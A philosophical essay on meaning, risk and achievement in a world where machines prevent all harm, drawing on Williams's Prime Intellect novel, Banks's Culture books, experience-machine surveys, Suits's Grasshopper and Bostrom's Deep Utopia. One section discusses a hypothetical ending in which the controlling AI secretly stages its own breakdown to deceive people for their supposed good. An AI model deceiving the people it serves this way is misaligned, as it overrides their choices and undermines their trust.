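Prime Intellect explained that the disease had destroyed brain tissue and damaged the data that made her conscious and able to remember. The machine's main copy of her was beyond repair, so it had rebuilt her from partial, temporary copies left over from its routine work, which it had already marked for erasure. Nothing turned out to be missing, but it admitted that there had been a small chance of failure.

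The stake was real because Caroline might have stopped existing for good, she had left herself no way out, and the loss would have extended far beyond the exhibition. The machine could not give her any memory of the last part of the illness, and that loss was permanent. It offered a recording, which she found a poor substitute.

The disease itself frightened her, not the risk of permanent death. She expected to wake up afterwards as usual.

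The lone swimmer calculation helps to explain why Prime Intellect banned any repetition. The swimmer would have lost forty years by drowning. If someone who would otherwise live for another billion years runs a one-in-a-million risk of permanent death, her expected loss is 1,000 years. If she would otherwise live forever, her expected loss is infinite, however small the risk. Permanent death is therefore far too large a stake for an immortal player's game, unless the player places little value on the distant future. Caroline may well be such a player, but Prime Intellect doesn't try to find out.

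The episode improved Caroline's standing. Every year since the Change, a woman named Raven has held a party for people who killed someone when death was still permanent. About 700,000 people qualify for a formal invitation. Caroline had never killed anybody, but Raven let her in because she had come closer than anyone else to a successful murder in Cyberspace, even though the victim was herself.

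At the party, the guests toast Prime Intellect for making the world safe from people like them, then pour their drinks on the floor. They miss consequences too, but most of those they remember fell on other people. Fred misses the old world, where his victims had everything to lose.

### Turning down the backup

In Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, people may take the risk that Prime Intellect forbids. The Culture is a rich civilisation spread across the galaxy, and its most powerful members are machines called Minds. Minds follow their own ethical judgement rather than fixed laws like Asimov's, and mostly look after people because they want to. A citizen can store a copy of her mind to be revived in a new body if she dies, but she may refuse.

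In *Look to Windward* (2000), some inhabitants of Masaq', an artificial world, go lava rafting or take up other lethal sports without a backup. If one of them dies, the Mind that runs Masaq' has no copy to restore her from.

A stake can be real even if the rafter could have removed it beforehand with a word. The poker player also chose to bet her rent, and climbers choose their mountains. Choosing a risk doesn't make the loss any smaller, provided that nobody can take the choice back once things go wrong. The second condition therefore allows chosen stakes and excludes only those that a person can still cancel when the loss arrives.

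A lifeboat crew, however, accept the danger of drowning because people need rescuing, and would gladly do the same work without the danger. The rafter has added the danger on purpose, since she could have the same heat, speed and difficult steering with a backup. Her stake is as real as theirs, but she needs a separate reason for wanting it. In a world where nobody needs rescuing, almost every mortal stake would be like hers.

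Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988) is about a different kind of loss. Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, has grown bored with winning. A small robot tempts him to cheat for a perfect victory that nobody in the Culture has achieved, then threatens to publish the evidence. Exposure would damage his reputation, though not his health or wealth, and the Minds could not repair a reputation because it consists of other people's opinions. To avoid disgrace, he agrees to travel to the brutal Empire of Azad and compete in the game that decides who rules it.

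In one of his matches there, the players bet parts of their bodies. Losing would only inconvenience Gurgeh, because his people can grow back whatever he loses, but his opponent's injury would be permanent.

### What safety leaves at risk

A machine can heal a broken leg without anyone else's help, but a damaged reputation recovers only if other people change their minds. In Cyberspace, a wish that affects other people needs their consent, which nobody can get simply by asking the machine.

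Party hosts have to attract guests with famous company, an exhibition or something else they can't get at home, where everyone can have unlimited food and drink. Prime Intellect will keep out gatecrashers, but it won't force anyone to come. After one of Caroline's deaths, the man who staged it wants to keep a memento that was once part of her body. Prime Intellect tells him that the decision is hers, and she refuses, saying that they aren't that close.

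Banks imagines a similar shortage in *Look to Windward*. The Minds can supply perfect recordings of a new symphony, but the concert bowl can't hold everyone who wants to hear its first performance. People begin trading for tickets, though their society has no money, and some even agree to go camping with people they can't stand in exchange for a seat.

Love also remains uncertain. Out of trillions of people, Caroline respects only a handful enough to think of them as lovers, and any of them could lose interest in her. Prime Intellect can imitate love, and many people ask it to appear as an attractive partner. This partner will never leave them, but because it cannot turn anyone down, its company is no evidence that anybody likes them.

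Betrayal is still possible for much the same reason. Prime Intellect prevents unwanted force but not lies, and Caroline's deception of AnneMarie led to one of the few lasting losses in Cyberspace. A stricter machine might also forbid lying. But to protect people from heartbreak, it would have to control whom they loved or alter how they felt, as Williamson's humanoids did.

Caroline could lose her friends and her ranking, yet she is still dissatisfied, so social stakes are evidently not enough for everyone. But they show that people can still have something to lose after a machine has abolished death and injury.

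Roger Williams also set a short story, "A Casino Odyssey in Cyberspace", in the novel's universe. A casino needs money that people mind losing, but ordinary money in Cyberspace buys only what Prime Intellect would give away. The story's casino therefore uses a currency called the Bugsy, which its holder can spend to make another human being suffer. Prime Intellect will simulate a sufferer for anyone who asks, but it won't supply a real one on request, so the value of a Bugsy depends on the victim being real.

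This gives the gamblers a stake, but things other than misery could back such a currency. An hour of a particular person's company would work as well, since Prime Intellect cannot supply that without her consent either. The ticket traders on Masaq' use favours. Williams chose the cruellest currency available, which suits a world whose most prominent citizens include Fred and Raven.

### Whether believing is enough

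At the end of *The Player of Games*, Banks reveals that the robot blackmailing Gurgeh was working for the Culture's secret service, which wanted him to go to Azad. The robot may never have meant to ruin him. Gurgeh still feared disgrace and made the long journey to Azad to avoid it, because people respond to what they believe is at stake.

Roger Williams suggests that his novel may end with a deception of this kind. In his essay, he imagines an unwritten ninth chapter in which Lawrence and Caroline wake in Cyberspace after their apparently mortal life in the empty world. In this version, the machine staged its own breakdown. It had learned that it could not rely entirely on what people thought they needed, and it was working out how to keep them happy in the long term.

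| | She believes she could lose something | She does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **She could** | A lava rafter without a backup | Caroline with rabies |
| **She could not** | Caroline in the last chapter, if the machine staged it | Caroline in Timothy's cave |

If the ending were staged, no day would ever have depended on the couple's efforts, but much of their experience would be the same. They could still find each day worth working for, because people can be unsure of something that a machine has secretly guaranteed. Their work would still have tired them, and whatever they came to feel for each other would be genuine.

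Williams expects Caroline to be furious when she wakes up. If only belief mattered, she would have little to complain about, because the belief had its intended effect. Suppose a farmer learns that a rich uncle has been secretly adding to her harvest for thirty years. She has never gone hungry and may have enjoyed the work, but she was wrong to think she was feeding her family. Caroline could make the same complaint, and she could also object to the lie.

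The deception would also be difficult to repeat. Once Caroline had caught the machine deceiving her, she would suspect that any later hardship was staged, even if it was real. Williams suggests that the machine might use controlled forgetting, but that would require another deception to protect the first.

A person could also agree to all this in advance, by asking for a life in which death seemed permanent and asking to forget the request. Nobody would have wronged her, but she would still face only imaginary dangers. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to consider a similar offer.

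### Nozick's offer

Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his later version, from 1989. The machine can make a person feel that she is writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone who loves her in return. She enters for life and forgets entering. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so she need not stay outside to help others. She can also choose a random device that makes her experiences uncertain, so she can have as many apparent stakes as she likes.

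Most people say they would refuse. Philosophers have often treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism, because a person who turns down a more pleasant life seems to care about something besides how life feels. The argument is that if so many people care about living in reality, the best explanation may be that reality is good for them. It fails if something else explains the refusals better, such as a reluctance to give up a familiar life.

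To separate a preference for reality from a preference for the familiar, Kolber proposed in 1994 that philosophers ask people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put versions of this question to students, telling them to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine. In the part that *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, the operators apologise for connecting the wrong person. The student can go back to real life, or stay and have the operators erase the conversation from memory.

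The Chronicle of Higher Education reported results for three versions, each with a different description of the student's real life. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each version had 24 participants, and the numbers in the last column are calculated from that figure.

| Real life outside the machine | Share choosing reality | Students, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 54% | 13 |
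| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 3 |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 12 |

De Brigard attributes these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He argues that the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's offer, so their refusal is not evidence that they value contact with reality.

The Monaco result supports him to some extent, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But the samples are very small. Monaco and the version with no description differ by one student, and the 54% is compatible with a true share from about 35% to 72%. For the reversed machine, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% from the prison version, where students had an obvious reason to stay. In the version with no description, about half were willing to give up everything they knew for a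 reality they knew nothing about, which familiarity cannot explain but a concern for reality can.

### Familiarity, caution and friends

*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes evidence that people overvalue what they already have. In one experiment, students who filled in a survey received a mug or a chocolate bar at random. They could swap it for the other at no cost, but only about 10% did. If what they received had not affected their preferences, about half should have wanted to swap.

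People find it harder to swap a whole life than a mug, and their reasons are not always irrational. In a scenario that Weijers calls the Trip to Reality, someone at a conference learns that she is in an experience machine and takes a pill to see the real world. The real world is slightly duller than the one she knows. Most of her friends and relatives are in machines of their own or have never existed, and her real father is not the man she knows as Dad. She can then take another pill to go back and forget the trip.

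A woman who goes back may be biased towards what she has. She may also be sensibly cautious, as Weijers notes, because she knows little about how her life outside would turn out. Or she may miss her father. He is a simulation, but if she loves the Dad she grew up with, wanting him back is hardly the same kind of mistake as overvaluing a mug.

The same difficulty affects De Brigard's scenarios. *A response to experience machine* credits him with removing the worry that a person's choice would mean abandoning people who depend on her. But Weijers points out that the students could still lose all their existing relationships by unplugging, so their answers may reflect attachment to people more than to the status quo.

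In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to reduce these distortions. When he gave participants Nozick's original scenario, 84% refused the machine. In his most heavily revised version, participants chose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there, and 55% chose the machine.

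The total shift was about 40 percentage points. Weijers later attributed 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. A stranger's life is also less familiar than one's own, so familiarity might account for up to 24 points, but removing irrelevant details was the largest single step. About a third of those who refused the original machine had objections that the scenario ruled out, such as the fear that it would malfunction. In the revised version, 45% still chose reality for the stranger, even though she had enjoyed herself more in the machine.

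Later studies also found that the answers depend heavily on the offer. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 71% refused a machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. A person who takes the pill stays in the real world and can still lose her job or her husband, though she may not mind as much. Accepting it shows that she is willing to change how life feels, but not that she is willing to leave reality.

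Weijers presented two further surveys, which had not been peer reviewed, at a workshop in 2018. He described a machine that provided hard problems, striving and grief as well as greater enjoyment, so that life inside would seem to have stakes. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% thought accepting a permanent place in it would be best for them. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept.

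He takes the 26-point increase as a sign that existing relationships are a large part of what people value in reality. That is plausible, but the friends' decision could also have made the machine seem safer or more attractive, since people have some reason to think an offer is good if everyone they trust has accepted it. Still, almost a third of the second group preferred reality, even though they would never see any of these people again.

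These surveys used different wording and different kinds of participants, so refusal rates of 84%, 71% and 58% are not evidence that people are becoming more willing to accept the machine. They do show that the usual refusal is less consistent than philosophers once assumed.

### The deceived businessman

Comparing two lives that feel exactly the same is a more direct test of whether reality matters. Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who dies happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version, he has the same experiences, but everyone is deceiving him for their own gain. A hedonist has to say the two lives were equally good for him, while most people think the first was better.

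Familiarity and caution don't affect this comparison, since nobody is moving from one life to another. The businessman had something to lose in both lives, because his family might or might not love him. In the second life they didn't, so he lost what he had hoped for without ever finding out.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a related objection to comparisons between a real life and an identical one in a machine. Only the real life contributes anything to the world, so people may prefer it on moral grounds and mistake this for a judgement about what is good for the person living it. In Kagan's case, people might similarly mistake disgust at the family for a judgement about how well the businessman's life went. But a person can condemn the family and still feel sorry for the businessman, which would be odd if the deception had done him no harm.

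Rowland (2017) asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, only one of them in touch with reality. More than 90% chose the real one, but he did not let anyone answer that the lives were equally good. Choosing reality also meant giving up no pleasure, so someone who was almost certain that only pleasure matters would still choose the real life in case she was wrong. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

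De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still doubts that people value reality itself. He adds that people may refuse the machine because they are averse to risk, and discusses *Second Life*, a virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But the other people in *Second Life* are real, and a friend there can take offence and never log in again. The example is good evidence that people can do without a physical setting, but weak evidence that they would be equally happy with simulated friends. The other people in Cyberspace are real too, because Prime Intellect can make everything there except other human beings.

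Status quo bias should also make readers cautious about the opinions of people in Cyberspace. Timothy and nearly all the other inhabitants have never lived anywhere else, so they would probably want to stay even if another world would suit them better. Caroline's preference is harder to dismiss this way, because she has spent about 85% of her life in Cyberspace and still prefers the world in which she was dying of cancer.

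## Challenge and achievement without danger

Caroline objects to more than the lack of danger in Cyberspace. Late in the novel she tells Prime Intellect that people need "something to fight, to resist, to work for", and that when a machine gives them everything, they can only mark time. Climbing a hill, learning Greek and building a boat all give people something to work for, and a machine could allow all three without letting anyone die. If challenge is enough to give a life purpose, a harm-proof world needs only to offer enough hard things to do.

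Caroline's own experience doesn't fit her argument well, because she recently spent nine months on the most absorbing work anyone does in Cyberspace.

### Lawrence's Task

Lawrence lives on an island at one pole of a small planet and does not want company. Anyone who insists on seeing him has to accept his Task. Williams describes the visitor arriving naked at the opposite pole, beside stone tablets on which Lawrence has written that he sincerely hopes she will fail. Prime Intellect won't answer her there.

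The first hazard is an enormous sun, which rises with almost no warning. It catches Caroline in the open, and she blisters her feet sprinting thirty metres to a better boulder. The machine has also stopped powering her body, and she is briefly enraged to notice that she is hungry. She swims towards a crashed spaceship a kilometre offshore and survives the next sunrise by diving. Inside the ship she climbs a ladder in complete darkness, throws debris across a hole in the floor to judge its width, jumps it, and finds the handle that turns on the lights. The ship has food, tools and a huge broken computer, which a visitor must repair to fly to the island.

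For nearly two hundred years, four or five people a day have accepted the Task. The total and the shares below follow from that rate.

| Stage | People | Share of those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the Task | About 330,000 | |
| Turned on the ship's power | A couple of hundred | About 1 in 1,600 |
| Repaired the computer | Fewer than 40 | Fewer than 1 in 8,000 |
| Flew to Lawrence | 8 | About 1 in 41,000 |

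Caroline recognises the computer's circuit boards as copies of Prime Intellect's original hardware. Repairing them would feel like approving of the machine, so she refuses and instead builds an outrigger canoe, which nobody has tried before. She welds the canoe, nearly twenty metres long, from empty metal cylinders and loads it with food for two years. Eighty-six days after entering the ship, she sails around the island and notes how much of the ship and the high ground she can still see at various distances. She uses these sightings and the planet's curve to work out that she has about 6,000 kilometres to go.

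She rows 5,000 strokes, climbs to the bow and the stern to stretch, and does this ten times before she sleeps. Trade winds carry her to the equator in sixty days. The second half takes twice as long and four times as much work, and she lands 186 days after setting out.

The same woman was bored by the end of the first tunnel in Timothy's cave. Rowing is far more monotonous than the cave, but Williams writes that she shut out every other thought and memorised the pattern of lines in the sky when she started to get bored. When Lawrence greets her on the beach, she needs a moment to recognise her own name. Her measurements, welding and choice of course decide whether she completes the voyage, whereas the cave was supposed to kill her however well she did.

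She cannot die permanently in either place. She does get hurt, and if she failed, she would lose months of work and her meeting with Lawrence. That is a real stake by the earlier conditions, unless he would let her try again. But people risk such losses in ordinary safe lives too. The voyage also fits Williams's theory that people enjoy what changes them, since she arrives stronger than she left. On this evidence, Cyberspace can give her something to resist and work for.

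A defender of Caroline could reply that her purpose came from outside the Task. She has come to accuse Lawrence of murdering the four hundred inhabited worlds that Prime Intellect put in storage, and she would have gone to see him by bus if he had allowed it. By the end of the voyage she has nearly lost track of why she came, so she could be absorbed in it without thinking about her reason, but without that reason she might never have started. A purpose can make a trip worthwhile even when the traveler isn't thinking about it, as when someone rowing medicine to an island thinks only of the oars for a week.

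The eight people who flew to Lawrence are harder for Caroline to explain. Three were fans of his, but the other five were Death Jockeys devoted to games, who took the Task to see whether they could do it, told him it was an excellent puzzle, and left. They evidently needed no further purpose. Their leaving is weak evidence that the puzzle meant little to them once they had solved it, since climbers also leave summits they valued reaching. Williams does not say whether the five were content afterward.

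Nearly everyone else fails the Task, most within hours. It is a poor model for a challenge meant to give people purpose, because Lawrence designed it to keep people away. When he sees that Caroline may reach him by boat, he decides to make the planet bigger.

### The Grasshopper's utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people in a perfect world would spend their time much as those five visitors did. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defends Aesop's grasshopper, who plays all summer and starves in winter, as "a working Utopian whose time has not yet come" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

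Thomas Hurka explains the longer answer in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. A game has three elements:

- The *prelusory goal* is a result that someone could describe and achieve without the game, such as a ball in a hole or a person on top of a mountain.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. Golfers may not carry the ball to the hole, and mountaineers may not take a helicopter.
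- The *lusory attitude* is the player's willing acceptance of those rules because they make the game possible.

A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine meets the first two conditions but not the third. He would drop the inefficient method if he could, so he isn't playing.

By this definition, the Task was a game for the five Death Jockeys, who wanted the obstacles, but not for Caroline. Like the farmer, she put up with the obstacles because Lawrence left her no other way to reach him. Even when she refused to repair the computer, she did it as a protest, not to make the journey more interesting.

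Suits's utopia meets every need at the moment it arises, by means of a telepathic button. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody in utopia has to do anything in order to get something else.
2. Whatever people do there, they do for its own sake.
3. Anyone who still works towards a goal, although the button would deliver it, has chosen an unnecessary obstacle.
4. All striving in utopia is therefore game-playing.

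One inhabitant builds houses by carpentry instead of ordering them telepathically because carpentry takes more skill. Others do science in the same spirit.

The argument makes a stronger case that games would survive than that nothing else would. Friends could still talk and people could still look at the sea, and neither activity needs an obstacle. Learning the violin is not obviously a game either, since the button could not make someone play well without also giving them the skill. Hurka accepts that playing games is good in itself but denies that it is the supreme good.

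Suits was uneasy about his utopia too. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes a passage in which the inhabitants come to believe that lives that are "merely games" are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then one another, that houses made by people are worth more than houses made by computers. Eventually they ban the computers, forget that carpentry was ever a game, and go back to work. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes Suits as leaving his readers a choice between oblivion and delusion. Either people see that all their striving is trivial and vanish on the spot, or they invent a shortage to keep themselves busy.

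Caroline has much the same objection to Timothy's cave. But the prediction assumes that people can't knowingly enjoy something trivial for long, and crossword solvers do it every morning. They usually have other things in their lives as well, and nobody has tested whether people would still enjoy crosswords in a utopia that offered nothing else.

The Grasshopper's own solution is to promise games far better than ours. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, argues that this promise undermines the rest of the Grasshopper's case. We can't imagine the culture of people who have never needed anything, so we can't know what their games would be like and have no reason to accept that playing them is the ideal life. This seems too strict, because some of our own games already have no point at which someone wins. Two friends who try to keep a shuttlecock in the air are playing to keep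 the game going, and people who invent games can go on inventing them. Such examples make a life of games easier to imagine, though they don't show that it would satisfy anyone for a thousand years.

According to Research Outreach, Deborah Vossen proposes that the purpose of utopian games would be a mindful state she calls being in the zone. Caroline seems to have been in a similar state for much of her voyage, but it did not last. After Lawrence took her to his house and fed her, she collected herself and accused him of murder.

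### What makes something an achievement

The American philosopher Gwen Bradford has an account of achievement that covers difficult activities other than games. Bradford (2016) summarises her view in *Featured Philosop-her*, where she defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that leads to a product. The product need not be valuable. The first ascent of Everest was a great achievement, even though standing on a mountain does no good to anyone.

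Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm though not for most adults. Achievement also requires competence, which rules out succeeding through confusion or by a fluke, such as winning the lottery. A little luck is allowed, as in the development of penicillin. One visitor to Lawrence's ship happened to find the flashlight before the holes in the floor. If he had gone on to repair the computer, Bradford could still have credited him with the repair.

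Neither challenge nor achievement requires danger. Making a soufflé or growing a bonsai tree can be an achievement. Danger can make a task harder because it is difficult to think clearly while frightened, but a noisy room or a tight deadline might add the same difficulty.

The value of difficulty is less obvious, since people spend so much effort avoiding it. Bradford explains it through perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. She counts the will among these capacities, and difficult activity exercises it a great deal. Competence also exercises reason.

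Hurka emphasises the structure of the activity and offers a simple way to score it, which he admits is artificial. Suppose each goal a person achieves is worth one point, plus a point for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Caroline's voyage might look like this, with the goals much simplified:

| Goal | Means to it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reach Lawrence | All six goals below | 7 |
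| Build a boat | Cut floats, make a sail | 3 |
| Find the way | Measure the planet, learn the sky | 3 |
| The four smallest goals | None | 4 |
| **Total** | | **17** |

Seven unconnected goals would score seven points. If Prime Intellect had put her on the beach, reaching Lawrence might have scored one. If she had sunk within sight of the island, she would have lost the seven points for the final goal, because Hurka gives that goal value only when the person achieves it.

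Bradford and Hurka would probably admire different parts of the trip. Rowing tens of thousands of strokes a day takes enormous willpower but very little ingenuity, and Hurka suggests that achievements that repeat the same step may have little value. He finds it hard to say why anyone admires weightlifters more than people who win pie-eating contests. Designing the boat takes the kind of complicated planning that raises an achievement's score on his account. Some tax returns take complicated planning too, which suggests that an achievement's value doesn't depend on complexity alone.

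According to *Games and the Good Life*, Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of the joint paper with Hurka, thinks achievement in a game matters only because playing is already good. If he is right, games in a safe world can be worthwhile without being difficult, since a child running through a sprinkler already has the main good, which is play.

Hurka thinks utopia would lack one important good. A person there could go through the steps of farming or medicine, but she could not have the satisfaction of feeding or curing anybody, because the button would feed and heal everyone anyway. He thinks an activity is better in itself when it produces something good, which is why Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than a golfer who worked equally hard. Caroline's voyage is a mixed case. Nobody in Cyberspace was hungry, so she could not feed anyone there, but she believed she might help four hundred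 worlds.

### When a word would do

An obvious objection to much of this is that effort seems to lose its point when the result is available instantly. Suppose that on the 150th day of rowing, Caroline could say a word and be standing on Lawrence's beach. If she wants to be there, she should say it, and if she doesn't, she has no reason to row there.

Suits's distinction between the goal and the game answers part of this objection. Saying the word would put her on the beach without her having rowed there, so she should take that shortcut only if all she wants is to reach it.

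Mountaineering shows that people want to reach a summit by their own effort even when there is an easier way up. In 2005 the French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest, and climbers kept paying to go up on foot. Few of them could have hired his helicopter, so Yr Wyddfa, or Snowdon, in Wales is a better test. A railway has run to the top since 1896, and great numbers of people still walk up in sight of the trains. Most keep to well-marked paths, so they are probably not avoiding the railway because they want to risk their lives.

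The objection is right about effort that serves some other purpose. It would be disgraceful for a rescue team to walk up a mountain for the satisfaction of it while an injured man waited at the top. If a machine rescued everyone instantly, the rescuers' job would not become a game, because they did it for the injured. Underhill lost his work to the humanoids in this way, and a hobby would not have brought back his customers.

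A walker on Yr Wyddfa can't summon a train halfway up when her knees hurt, but in Cyberspace anyone can get help by asking. Few people would keep up a hobby through its hardest moments if they could end the difficulty by speaking. The Task works partly because Prime Intellect does not answer calls for help. Suits's utopians outlawed the shortcut, which stopped their neighbours from using it too. A time-limited Contract would be fairer, since it binds only the person who asks for it.

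The reasons for making things by hand divide in a similar way. Bradford points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. They do this in their spare time, when they are freest to choose, so she takes it as a sign that they value the difficulty. Some presumably do it for other reasons, such as the smell. But a man who bakes because his neighbours are hungry has no reason to continue once they have all the bread they want.

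A handmade thing can also matter to the person who receives it, even when a machine could make one just as good. Prime Intellect could copy a woman's wooden bowl exactly, but the copy would not be the bowl her grandmother carved. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade, partly because they felt the products contained love.

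IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human. People kept playing anyway, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Most of them were never going to be world champion, so they lost nothing when computers overtook the best humans. They want to beat someone at about their own level, and they regard secretly consulting a computer as cheating because it lets a player win without working out the moves.

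People at the very top of a field can lose their motivation when a machine outperforms them. The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost four out of five games to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he explained that even if he became the best human player, there would still be an opponent he could not defeat. Gay, the young violinist in "With Folded Hands", gives up for the same reason. Both had hoped to be among the best, which depends on how well others perform, including machines. A safe world that still gives people difficult things to do can therefore badly disappoint those who wanted to be unsurpassed.

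### How people value effort

Psychologists have some evidence about ordinary difficulty, little of it involving danger. Much of it concerns flow, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task that stretches a person's abilities without overwhelming them. For *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), he and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to 78 working adults for a week. Whenever the pager sounded, the participants wrote down what they were doing, how challenging it was and how much skill they were using. Both challenge and skill were above the person's own average in 54% of reports from work, but only 18% of those from leisure.

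This should worry anyone planning a world without jobs, because people do not reliably fill free time with demanding activities, even though these tend to go with better experience. The people studied were also less motivated at work than at leisure, so they often wished to be away from the conditions that suited them best. If a harm-proof world offered challenges only on request, people might therefore ask for too few. However, the study counted people as being in flow when they scored high on challenge and skill, which does not show that they were absorbed. Fong, Zaleski and Leach (2015) pooled later studies and found a moderate link between flow and a good balance of challenge and skill. Clerks and assembly workers can have this balance without any danger to their lives.

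*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people and other animals both avoid effort and value it. They usually take the easier of two routes to the same reward, yet they often value a reward more when they have worked for it, and sometimes they choose effort they could have avoided. One explanation is that they justify hard work afterwards by deciding the result was worth it. Another is that effort has so often led to rewards in the past that people come to find effort itself rewarding.

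The second explanation would matter a great deal in Cyberspace. Caroline grew up in a world where nothing came without work, so she had a century to learn the connection. Timothy, who can have anything by asking, may never have learned it. If so, the generation that grew up before the Change might enjoy unnecessary obstacles far more than its descendants do, and a utopia of games could slowly run short of players. The ages of the five gamers who reached Lawrence might help settle this, but Williams does not give them.

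In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) used bids to measure how much more people value things they have made themselves. Some participants assembled a plain storage box, while others inspected one that was already assembled. The builders bid 78 cents on average for their box, 63% more than the 48 cents the others bid. In another experiment, people who had folded an origami crane or frog offered 23 cents for it, while people who had not made it offered 5 cents. Others offered 27 cents for origami by experts. The beginners also expected other people to share their high opinion of their work.

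People who assembled a whole box bid $1.46 for it, while people who had to stop before the last steps bid 59 cents. When participants built a Lego set and then saw it taken apart, the extra value from building it disappeared. This fits Hurka's view that the final goal counts only if the person achieves it. On that view, the goal of Lawrence's Task did not count for the 330,000 or so people who took it up and came away with only a sunburn.

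Later tests have mostly supported the finding. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) reproduced it in a conceptual replication. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) found that five- and six-year-olds placed extra value on a toy they had made, while three- and four-year-olds did not. The effect therefore appears early in childhood but not from the start, so people may learn it.

The experiments are better evidence about how people value boxes they built than about purpose in life. The sums were small, the work took minutes, and the researchers decided who would build. The origami result could also reflect a mistake, since the folders misjudged what their crumpled frogs were worth to other people. Suits's utopians make this mistake about their houses. But someone who loves a frog because she folded it is mistaken only if she also expects others to pay for it.

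### Purposes found and purposes made

Several writers on artificial intelligence have considered the same question, because they expect machines to do most useful work better than people. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe "ikigai risks", a term they credit to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Ikigai* is a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. The fear is that machines will outperform people at art, research and everything else that has given their lives meaning, leaving them safe and comfortable but without purpose. Grey and Segerie mention that people might create artificial constraints to keep themselves relevant, but ask whether meaning preserved this way would be authentic enough to satisfy them.

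Their description does not distinguish between being outperformed and being unneeded. Nearly everyone is already worse than somebody at everything they do, and chess players cope with this well enough. A doctor whose patients no longer need her has suffered a different loss, one she would have suffered even if the machine were only as good as she was.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher accepts that automation can break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, but he thinks most people should be glad to see paid work go. People could merge with machines to stay useful, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which they devote themselves to games and other activities that have little importance beyond the activities themselves. This doesn't require headsets, and playing in a village chess club would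 count. Drawing on Suits, he argues that such a life still offers skill and achievement.

A chess club does not restore the good that Hurka thought utopia would lack, because its members aren't curing anyone. The best reply is Hurka's own. A perfect world also has no room for compassion towards people in real pain, and few would bring back the pain to make room for it. He thinks a utopia of games could still be better on balance than any world in which people need rescuing.

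The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would live for in a "solved world", where technology can do everything that human effort used to do. He distinguishes natural purposes from artificial ones, which people create in order to have a purpose. A woman might resolve to cross an ocean without help, or ask a friend to set her the challenge. The shortcut objection has little force here, because she can make her own effort part of the goal, so that no machine could achieve it for her. Advanced technology could even make her care desperately about the crossing, but if she chose to have that desire induced, she would be uncomfortably close to the addict in Parfit's example.

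A natural purpose is one that a person finds already there, and Bostrom thinks that some could survive even in a solved world. People might have reason to continue a tradition or honour the dead, which would lose its point if a machine did it for them. Other people's wishes can also give someone a purpose. If a man wants his sister at his wedding, a perfect replica will not do, so she has a reason to go herself, however advanced the technology. Most such reasons are fairly small, and people who want to save lives may find them a poor substitute.

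Caroline did find a large natural purpose in Cyberspace, which was to do something about the four hundred stored worlds. Nobody invented it to keep her occupied, and Prime Intellect would not do it for her. But she had this purpose only because Prime Intellect had done something terrible to them. If Lawrence had defined "human" more generously, those worlds would have been safe too, and she would have had no reason to build the boat except enjoyment.

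## Risk and hardship as sources of courage, care and growth

Caroline's voyage got its purpose from a disaster, and several philosophers think much of what people admire in one another also depends on trouble. They argue that nobody can be brave without danger or generous when nobody lacks anything, so a machine that ended danger and want would take away much of human goodness.

Danger might contribute to a good life in three ways. A woman who loves riding her motorcycle, for example, could believe any of these:

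- The danger is good in itself, and makes the ride better whatever else it leads to.
- The danger makes possible something else she values, such as the nerve it takes to ride well.
- The danger merely comes with the speed and the open road, and she would happily do without it.

Motorcyclists can already buy vests that inflate when they fall off. Suppose one made every crash harmless. If the danger is only a side effect of riding, a rider should buy the vest. If she values her courage, she has to work out whether she would still need any while wearing it. If the danger is good in itself, she has some reason not to buy it, even if nothing else about riding would change.

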